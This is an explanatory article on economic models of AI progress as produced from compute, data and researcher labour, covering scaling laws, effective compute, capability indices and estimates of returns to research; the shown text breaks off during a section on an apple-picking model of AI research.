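# AI progress as a production function of compute, data and researcher labor

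## What does it mean to model AI progress as produced from inputs?

Many economists and forecasters treat progress in artificial intelligence (AI) as the output of a process with measurable inputs. Developers combine computing power, data and algorithms to make a model. Researchers find the algorithms, and they also need computing power to run experiments. Someone who can measure these inputs and knows how they combine can try to work out how fast AI will improve and what would slow it down. The method comes from the economics of growth, where economists have used it for decades to study factories, industries and countries. Its use for AI is newer and more disputed because part of the output consists of new ideas, and it is far from clear that adding inputs reliably produces more of them.

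### Production functions, elasticities and bottlenecks

The basic tool is the production function, a rule that gives the output for each combination of inputs. In a bakery, for example, ten bakers with five ovens might make 1,000 loaves a day. The production function also gives the output for combinations the owner has never tried, such as ten bakers with twenty ovens.

Economists measure how much one input matters by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If 10% more bakers, working with the same ovens, make 6% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is about 0.6. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) writes elasticity as ε = ∂log Y/∂log X, which is the slope of output Y against input X on a graph with logarithmic axes. For a power function, Y = X^a,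 the slope is the same everywhere and equals the exponent a. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling the input always doubles the output.

A separate number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose bakers' wages rise by 10% relative to the price of ovens. If the cheapest way to bake the same bread now uses 20% more ovens per baker, σ is 2 and the two inputs are substitutes. If it uses only 5% more, σ is 0.5 and they are complements.

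The value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, matters a great deal when one input grows far more than the other. Suppose a bakery's ovens and bakers start in balance and count equally, and σ stays constant. If the bakery then gets a hundred times as many ovens but no more bakers, output rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, output does not quite double, and more ovens can never take it past double because the bakers have become the bottleneck. Much of the argument about AI research is over which of these cases it resembles, with researchers in place of bakers and chips in place of ovens.

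### Two layers of production

Economic models of AI usually contain two linked production functions. One describes producing output with existing methods, like baking from a recipe, and the other describes developing those methods, like writing the recipe.

The baking layer produces a model's capability from training compute (the computation that goes into training a model for release), data and algorithms. Algorithms are measured by algorithmic efficiency, or A, which is how many times less training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability than in some base year. On one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold. Many models of AI progress multiply training compute by A to get effective compute. If 2025 algorithms need a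 tenth of the compute that 2020 algorithms needed for the same capability, a developer with an unchanged stock of chips has ten times the effective compute. Data is harder to classify, because more data counts as a separate input, while better data selection usually counts as a gain in A.

In the recipe layer, research effort, R, produces growth in A. R combines researchers, experimental compute (the computation used to test ideas, outside the final training run) and, lately, AI systems that do research themselves. The stock of past discoveries can also make the next one easier or harder, and the usual equation, dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·R^λ, allows for either effect.

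The two layers affect progress at different speeds. If a company halves its training compute, its next model will be weaker. If it halves its research effort instead, A stays where it was and the next model is only slightly worse, but the loss grows over the years as the company makes fewer discoveries. The layers also compete for compute, because a chip that is running experiments cannot train a product at the same time. They can also form a loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models can help find better algorithms.

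In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) model research output as a single function of computing capital and AI researchers, and measure that output in papers, patents and benchmark scores. They take the elasticity of output to be 0.2 with respect to computing capital and 0.8 with respect to labor. They infer these values from the share of value that American research organizations pay to staff, rather than by fitting the function to data. With these elasticities, computing capital that doubles every two years would take ten years, or five doublings, to double output on its own. Papers and patents did double about every ten years.

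### What exactly is in dispute

All these models assume that the rate at which useful ideas arrive depends on inputs that people can measure and forecast. Douglas and Verstyuk give the simplest form, in which this rate is the number of scientists times a constant discovery rate. The economist Charles Jones (2021) argues in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that more researchers produce more ideas, just as more autoworkers produce more cars.

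Yet the same passage attributes new ideas to "hard work and serendipity", and the opposing view emphasizes the serendipity. It holds that a discovery depends on a lucky observation or an unusual mind and can't be scheduled.

AI progress can be modeled as produced from inputs even if ideas arrive at random, as long as research effort sets the average rate. If a field finds 100 useful ideas of similar size in an average year, the count will typically differ from the average by about ten, which is small enough for a useful forecast. If progress instead depends on great ideas that arrive once a decade on average, more than a third of decades will have none, and the average is little help to anyone planning for the next five years. So the disagreement is partly about whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few large ones, and partly about whether more effort raises the rate of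 the large ones at all.

The claim that AI progress is produced from inputs has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that algorithms improve faster with more researchers or more experimental compute, all else equal. The strong version is that inputs are enough to predict progress, so the right equation can turn a forecast of R into a usable forecast of A.

Evidence for the weak version is easy to find but needs careful interpretation. From the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by a steady 35% a year for decades, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Jones concludes that improvements became harder to find and that growing effort made up the difference. The same trends would also fit if chips had improved at their own pace whatever anyone spent. But Intel, Samsung and their competitors kept paying for all that research, which would be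 odd if it contributed nothing to better chips. This is a decent argument that inputs matter, but it gives very little help with predicting progress.

The strong version also requires that the list of inputs be complete, that the elasticities hold outside the range of past data, and that no single idea be big enough to swamp the rest. The figures that Douglas and Verstyuk collected show how easily these conditions can fail. Their equation tracks papers and patents well over the long run, but scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, roughly four times as fast as the equation predicts. One explanation they offer is that they mismeasured compute by assuming that AI research uses a constant share of the country's computing. That share has probably risen sharply, since the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, went from 1% of American investment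 in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. This explanation is plausible, and a faster-growing compute series would fit the benchmarks better, but revising an input after a fourfold miss does not show that the model can predict progress.

Researchers who model progress this way often acknowledge that they don't know the exact form of the production function. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, wrote that the shape of the production function for ideas makes future growth subject to a "fundamental uncertainty". For AI, Cunningham and colleagues think it is not obvious how to combine human researchers, AI systems and experimental compute in one function, because nobody understands well how much extra intelligence contributes to research. They would rather measure the elasticities directly, and keep measuring them, than commit to one formula.

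### Where the approach comes from

In the 1950s, Robert Solow and other economists tried to explain the growth of output per hour of work. They added up what extra labor and capital could explain and attributed the large remainder, now called the Solow residual, to technological change. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI the same way. They take the gain in capability, subtract what extra training compute would have brought on its own, and credit the rest to A. In both cases, every error in measuring the inputs ends up in the residual. This is a problem for AI because companies have disclosed little about the training compute of their models since 2024.

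Solow's growth model treated technological change as coming from outside the model, while *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) explained it as the result of deliberate investment by firms seeking profit. Romer's argument depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. In his example, a firm that puts 10,000 hours of engineering into a disk drive gets a 20-megabyte design, and with 20,000 hours it gets a 30-megabyte one. If the firm doubles its engineering hours and also builds two factories instead of one, it produces three times as much storage, because both factories use the better design. Like the disk drive design, an improved training algorithm takes a lot of work to find but can then be reused with almost no extra work.

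In Romer's model and others like it, the growth rate rises with the amount of research, so a growing population of researchers should have brought ever faster growth. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) showed that this had not happened in the industrialized economies, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that was consistent with their record. In such models, which economists call semi-endogenous, ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, so steady progress takes a research effort that keeps growing. Most production models of AI derive from Jones's model.

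Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, is usually credited with the first full application to AI forecasting. Cunningham and colleagues, however, call it only "an early formal model" and trace the economics back to 2017 work on AI and growth by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Davidson started from Bio Anchors, a forecast that used comparisons with biological brains to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. Bio Anchors assumed that algorithms and hardware would keep improving at a steady exponential rate. Davidson's January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes the main changes he made. In his model, algorithms and hardware improve in response to research spending, and AI systems take over part of that research as they become able to.

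In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (June 2023), Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, computation per dollar, and dollars spent. The software term comes from a research production function in which experimental compute has the same role as machines in a factory, and a shortage of it can slow research.

Davidson also noted that the model leaves out data. It assumes that developers will reach human-level AI by scaling and improving current methods, without a new paradigm, and that capabilities rise smoothly with research effort. The model therefore adopts something close to the strong claim as a working assumption, though Davidson gave about a 6% probability to a substantial jump near the human range, meaning more than ten years of ordinary progress at once. Later models have the same core. *GATE*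 (2025), a simulation of AI and the wider economy that the research group Epoch AI hosts online, also includes semi-endogenous growth in both hardware and software.

### Forecasts and limits on compute

Forecasts change by years depending on how far AI progress is determined by its inputs. With the same assumptions about how much compute human-level AI would need, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043, against 2053 for Bio Anchors. Much of the shift came from AI systems that speed up research before they reach human level, an effect that exists only if more research effort leads to faster progress. When Davidson tested which assumptions most affected the speed of the final stretch, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research ranked third and fourth, behind the difficulty of building human-level AI and the size of the gap left to cross.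 If ideas arrive at the same pace regardless of research effort, those two settings describe nothing real and the 2043 date loses much of its basis.

The effect of policies that limit compute depends on the same question. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that A was tripling every year, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calculations. Suppose a government freezes the size of the largest permitted training run and research carries on as before. After three years, a run of the same size has 27 times the effective compute, and the limit has lost most of its effect. A limit on the supply of chips also restricts the compute available for experiments. If chips and researchers are complements, research slows and the limit stays effective for longer. If they are good substitutes, companies can offset much of the limit by hiring more researchers.

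Limits of this sort can also arise without a treaty. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Such delays slow the training of large models, and they also slow the discovery of better algorithms if a discovery takes a lot of experimental compute. But if the most important advances come from rare ideas that need few chips, a limit on compute could work for years and then fail within months, with no earlier change in the inputs to signal it.

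## How do training compute, data and algorithms combine to make a more capable model?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a vast amount of text. In post-training, developers turn that predictor into a useful assistant. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. Pretraining has the best-studied production function in AI, and the output of that function is a quantity called loss.

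Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that assigns a probability of 8% to every correct token has a loss of 2.53. If it assigns 12%, the loss falls to 2.12.

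### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The largest had over 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fitted the results with a formula that researchers now call Chinchilla, after a model the team then trained:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^δ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly 6ND.

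The team's published coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" traced the error in the original Chinchilla scaling law to two causes. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and their paper had rounded the exponent on data from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected coefficients imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than the roughly 70 implied by the original ones. The team had used the ratio of 20 to train Chinchilla and had also found it by two other methods.

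One way to see how the inputs combine is to compare a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, a larger model trained on the same data, and a larger model trained on more data.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.333 |
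| 100 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.072 | 0.356 | 2.245 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |

The last two runs use the same compute, but the balanced one reaches a much lower loss. With only 20 billion tokens, the data penalty stays at 0.356 however large the model becomes, so the loss cannot fall below 2.173. The balanced run gets below that floor with only 10 billion parameters. Parameters and data are therefore complements, meaning that a shortage of either limits the gains from adding more of the other. The corrected coefficients imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.74.

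A developer who wants the lowest loss for a given amount of compute should increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. Ten times the compute then removes about a third of the avoidable loss (the part above E), and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. Returns diminish steadily, but under the formula more compute always helps, provided the data grows too.

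The formula fits well within the range of past experiments and less reliably beyond it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that coefficients from runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimate the benefit of extra data in very long runs. A newer formula in *Skaling* (2026) had errors about a third as large as Chinchilla's when extrapolating to bigger models on one set of runs, and less than half as large when extrapolating to more data. For the most distant extrapolations, though, the two formulas were about equally inaccurate. Using either to forecast models thousands of times larger than those in the experiments is a considerable risk.

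Developers have also moved away from the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because it doesn't account for the cost of running the model after training. A smaller model with more training data costs more to train to a given loss but less to use. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), companies now train frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

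### Effective compute

The coefficients in the Chinchilla formula are specific to one dataset and one set of training methods. Better methods lower the loss for the same N and D, and algorithmic efficiency, A, measures that improvement as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

Suppose researchers find a method that reaches a loss of 2.131 with 4 × 10^21 operations, where the balanced run in the table needed 1.2 × 10^22, so A has tripled. If the method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, a developer who still uses 1.2 × 10^22 operations reaches a loss of about 2.075, which would have taken 3.6 × 10^22 operations with the old method. A rival who keeps the old method and buys three times the compute reaches the same loss. Many models of AI progress therefore use only effective compute, the product of A and training compute, because it triples in either case.

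This equivalence is partly true by the definition of A. It also assumes that a method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which could be false. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent methods save more in large runs than in small ones. They give an extreme hypothetical in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A equals training compute, and further discoveries are useless until training compute increases.

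The two routes to a threefold gain also differ in how much data they need. On the balanced path, a developer who triples training compute needs about 1.7 times as many tokens, while one who finds a better method can use the same tokens as before. An improvement in algorithms is therefore worth more than the product suggests if good text is scarce.

### From loss to capability

Lower loss is useful only if it makes the model better at things people want done. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures this by combining results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a statistical fit gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, s. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

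1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D_b)))

A model scores 50% on average when its ECI equals the benchmark's difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty of about 145, the expected score is 25% for a model with an ECI of 140 and 72% for a model with an ECI of 150. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores alone, with no assumption about compute. Even so, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found, using an early version of the index, that capability rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of 2.72. Doubling compute then adds about 4.5 points, tripling it adds 7 and multiplying it by ten adds 15. If A and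 training compute matter only through their product, multiplying A by some factor adds as many points as multiplying compute by that factor. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would correspond to about 22 times the effective compute.

A slope of 6.5 probably overstates the effect of compute alone. It comes from comparing many models, and those with more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, so the slope includes gains from those algorithms too. Ho, Denain and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the methods and data were the same. Their average slope converts to roughly 4 or 5 ECI points per natural-log unit. At that rate, closing the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would take between 55 and 150 times the effective compute. But this estimate rests on only 12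 models, and the slope was considerably lower for the newest generation than for the other two, which the researchers could not explain.

They also related capability to a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If methods stay the same, their equation and the average Llama slope together imply that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about four times longer.

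### What reinforcement learning adds

These relations mostly describe what pretraining contributes, and pretraining loss can miss large gains from the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models on a capability index similar to Epoch's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, reproduces the figures. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. (These losses are far below those in the Chinchilla example because OpenAI measures them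 on computer code.)

With a slope of 6.5, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to a thirtyfold increase in effective compute, but almost none of that gain appears in the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss also barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that time to post-training and reasoning. The loss figures come from a small test set, and a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison.

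OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives pretraining more credit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge amount of data and that the other techniques mostly harness it. This is compatible with Kaplan's figures if pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements, so that reinforcement learning achieves more when it starts from a better predictor. In that case, a low loss would be valuable even when benchmarks don't yet reflect it.

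Outsiders can't easily test this, because companies have published little about how reinforcement learning scales. Cunningham and colleagues suggest post-training compute as one figure that would help. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many ECI points a tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute adds, or whether the gains flatten out sooner than in pretraining. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post by backslashN (2026), relays a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning. But outsiders can't use the total to work out how much capability rises with compute in either stage unless Anthropic also reveals how it divided the compute between them.

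### The supply of data

Developers can buy more chips, but the supply of human-written text to train on is limited. Epoch AI has estimated the stock of high-quality human text at about 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to the online reference site Longterm Wiki.

How soon they reach that limit depends heavily on how they use their compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a pretraining run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. If the developer uses the same compute to train a model a tenth of the size, which is much cheaper to run, it needs about 180 trillion tokens, or more than half of the stock. That is 2,000 tokens per parameter, the extreme that Patel and Han describe. Much of the demand for text therefore comes from developers wanting to make models cheap to use.

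So far there is no obvious sign that a shortage of text has stopped progress in pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. However, OpenAI measured this loss on its own code, and a company can improve its models' predictions of code by putting more code into the training mix, so the acceleration is weak evidence about the supply of other kinds of text.

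Better data selection can only partly make up for a limited supply of text. In small-scale experiments with methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han found that better data had saved more compute than better models had. But they expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. In a long training run, a developer who keeps only the best text also has to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

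Companies can also pay people to produce data. If an expert earns $100 an hour and writes 1,000 useful tokens in that time, a trillion tokens would cost $100 billion, so expert writing cannot replace web text in bulk. It makes sense in post-training, where a few thousand good examples or judgments can change how a model behaves.

A reinforcement-learning environment lets developers get more training data from the same amount of expert work. It is a set of tasks with a way to score the results, such as a broken program and the tests that a correct repair must pass. Once people have built the environment, the model can attempt each task thousands of times, so most of the training data comes from compute. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good environments and that AI systems could help design them.

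Synthetic data, text that a model generates for training, depends even more on compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the generating model is as large as the one being trained, a developer who replaces all human text with synthetic text needs about a third more compute. If only one generated token in ten is good enough to keep, the developer needs more than four times as much compute as for training on human text.

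There are very few public figures on how much AI companies spend on data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found only minimal estimates and suggested piecing some together from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. This gap is a serious problem for modeling AI progress because economists often infer an input's elasticity from its share of total cost, as Douglas and Verstyuk did for researchers and computing capital. They can't do that for data without knowing what companies pay for it.

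### Is data a separate input?

Human text is the clearest example of a separate input, because people wrote it for their own reasons and its quantity barely responds to what AI companies spend. But a company can get more expert data and reinforcement-learning environments by hiring people and running more chips. Economists would call these intermediate goods, which are made from other inputs and then used to make something else, like dough in a bakery.

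The distinction matters a lot for forecasts. If human text runs out but synthetic text is just as good, the extra third of compute in the favorable case would lower a developer's score by about 2 ECI points, using the slope of 6.5, and discarding nine tokens in ten would lower it by about 10. Either drop would happen once, and progress would then continue with compute and algorithms as before. If synthetic text adds nothing, the data penalty stops falling, and larger models bring the loss closer to a floor, as in the third row of the table.

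Reality probably lies between these cases, but nobody has shown publicly where. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a dataset without harming the model, and they regard this as a crucial open question. One reason for doubt is that a model trained on its own unfiltered output gets no new information about the world. Something else has to separate the good output from the bad, such as a test that a program must pass, a proof checker or an expert's judgment.

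How far compute can make up for a shortage of data depends on the subject. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check millions of attempts cheaply, so compute can produce much of the data. A plan for running a company may take years to evaluate, and each trial yields very little data. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating the narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from the broader ones needed across the economy. A shortage of data could hold back the broad abilities even while effective compute grows and the narrow abilities improve.

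## How does research effort turn into better algorithms?

Better algorithms raise effective compute just as more chips do, but researchers have to find them first. The usual law for that search comes from Jones's 1995 growth model:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·R^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, A, rises at a given moment, and R is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is easier to work with:

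(dA/dt)/A = θ·R^λ/A^β

More effort raises the growth rate, and if β is positive, a higher A lowers it. The constant θ sets the overall pace, and its value depends on the units.

The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to current effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes four times the effort. Economists usually explain a λ below 1 by duplication. Two teams may unknowingly test the same idea, so the field spends twice the effort on one result. A field that expands quickly may also have to hire weaker researchers.

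The exponent β describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If β is 0, a fixed staff can raise A by the same percentage every year, as in Romer's model. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year. For example, if A goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, its annual growth falls from 100% to 50% to 33%. When economists say that ideas get harder to find, they mean that β is above 0, so each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

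### The steady path

Suppose that R grows at a constant rate g_R and that A has settled into a constant growth rate g_A. The ratio R^λ/A^β must then be constant too, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. R^λ grows at the rate λ·g_R and A^β at the rate β·g_A, which gives

g_A = (λ/β)·g_R = r·g_R

The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If λ and β are positive, A moves toward this path. When A grows too slowly, effort rises faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth picks up. When A grows too fast, the opposite happens.

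These are continuously compounded rates, so A's yearly multiple is R's yearly multiple raised to the power r. If research effort triples each year, A also triples each year when r is 1, and grows about 1.7-fold a year when r is 0.5. If effort grows only 1.5-fold a year, A's growth settles at 1.5-fold a year when r is 1.

The growth of A takes time to adjust when the trend in effort changes. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and effort has been tripling for years, so A has been tripling too. The table shows the factor by which A grows each year after the trend in effort changes.

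| Year after the change | Effort still triples | Effort grows 1.5-fold a year | Effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Long run | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With constant effort, A keeps rising but its growth rate falls toward zero. The general solution of the law, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive by separating the variables, makes it clear why. Between times t₁ and t₂,

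A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ R^λ dt

If R is constant, the right side grows in proportion to time, so in the long run A grows roughly as time to the power 1/β, which is far slower than exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "fizzling out". This case assumes that better algorithms do not add to R. If AI systems do part of the research, R can rise with A even without more people or chips, and the slowdown may weaken or reverse.

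The steady path depends only on r, but λ also affects how quickly A reaches it. If λ and β were both 0.5 in the example, r would still be 1, but after effort growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, A would grow 2.6-fold, 2.1-fold and 1.9-fold in successive years instead of 2.4-fold, 1.9-fold and 1.7-fold. Near the path, the remaining gap shrinks at the rate λ·g_R. With λ = 1, half the gap closes in about eight months if effort triples each year, but in about 16 years if effort grows by 4.3% a year, as it has in the American economy since the 1930s.

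### Evidence from other fields

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that β is above 0. They divided the growth rate of a measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. This ratio would stay constant if β were 0 and λ were 1, but it fell in nearly every case they examined.

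In an earlier version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the 18-fold rise in semiconductor research by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. They then divided the total by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. From 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

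Yet semiconductors have the lowest positive β in the study, about 0.2, which corresponds to an r of about 5. The number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three-million-fold over those 43 years, so an 18-fold rise in the research effort needed for each doubling is small in comparison. In the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth was flat or falling, which implies a β above 3 and an r of only about 0.3.

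These results depend considerably on which companies are counted. Research effort rose 8-fold to 26-fold across narrower and broader counts of the semiconductor industry, and 347-fold at Intel alone. The Intel figure is misleading because the company did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so it mostly reflects Intel's own growth. Still, r would be about 7 with the narrowest industry count and under 3 with Intel alone.

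Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ was 1, partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. That doesn't correct for duplication, but they noted that a lower λ would change only the size of the decline. On a steady path, r is g_A divided by g_R, so assuming a lower λ would not change it. Assuming a λ of 0.5 would halve the estimate of β.

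Some of their other cases fit a constant β poorly. For cancer, research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell sharply. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. For cotton, research productivity rose over 40 years by one of two measures. New fields may therefore go through a period in which discoveries make later ones easier, and AI research could be in such a period. The blog Nintil reports that a follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund, using the same method outside the United States, also found ideas getting harder to find.

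Comparisons of r between fields also depend on the unit of progress. Nobody knows how many doublings of transistors equal one doubling of corn yields. The semiconductor result therefore does not mean that r is about 5 for AI.

### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the same American productivity data before turning to software. They fitted a version of the law with random fluctuations to the yearly figures from 1948 to 2014, rather than dividing one average growth rate by another. Their estimate of r for the whole economy was about 0.25, close to the earlier one. But they could not rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that research effort had no effect. The p-value was 0.13, so if research effort had no effect, a link at least this strong would still appear by chance about one time in eight.

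Adding researchers may still have raised American productivity, since a noisy record can easily hide a real effect. But the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, such as companies' willingness to keep paying for research.

The same data also show why λ and β are hard to estimate separately. When effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, an easy field with a lot of duplication produces the same two trends as a hard field with little duplication, so researchers can estimate only the ratio r. In the American data, effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating the two exponents. Researchers need a period when effort changed abruptly, and even then the two kinds of field differ only slightly, as with the 2.4-fold and 2.6-fold gains in the earlier example.

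Computer chess has better data. Volunteers' computers test proposed changes to Stockfish, a free chess program, and the project records how many tests they complete each day. Erdil and colleagues used that number as R. For A, they converted the program's gains in playing strength into the equivalent savings in computing time. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. With that λ, doubling the number of tests would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Here λ was significantly different from 0 (p = 0.004).

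Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times as high. That shortcut works best on a steady growth path, and Stockfish was probably not on one. With this λ and tests growing by 23% a year, closing half of any gap from that path takes almost eight years, and the record covers only 11. The record also includes a jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Even the better estimate could be wrong about cause and effect, because volunteers may contribute more computing time when the project is already going well.

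For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an overall rate of improvement and a count of people who published on the subject. They combined these with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
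| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

These intervals are too wide for forecasting. If effort in computer vision tripled every year, the low end would imply that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and the high end about 14-fold. The separate exponents are even less certain, with λ for vision anywhere from 0.3 to 6. Some of the inputs are also rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Counting authors also misses any growth in experimental compute, which may have caused much of the progress in vision.

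The law is therefore a reasonable way to organize the question, but data from other fields are of little help in estimating r for frontier AI. That estimate requires data on AI companies' own researchers and chips.

### What if AI researchers can reach only the easy ideas?

The law treats research effort as a single quantity and the state of knowledge as a single number, A. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop both simplifications. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple, though slowly. An AI agent picks quickly but reaches only a share h of them, those on the low branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

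h·e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1−h)·e^(−k_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on humans and agents, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples and the second covers the high ones, which spending on agents does not affect.

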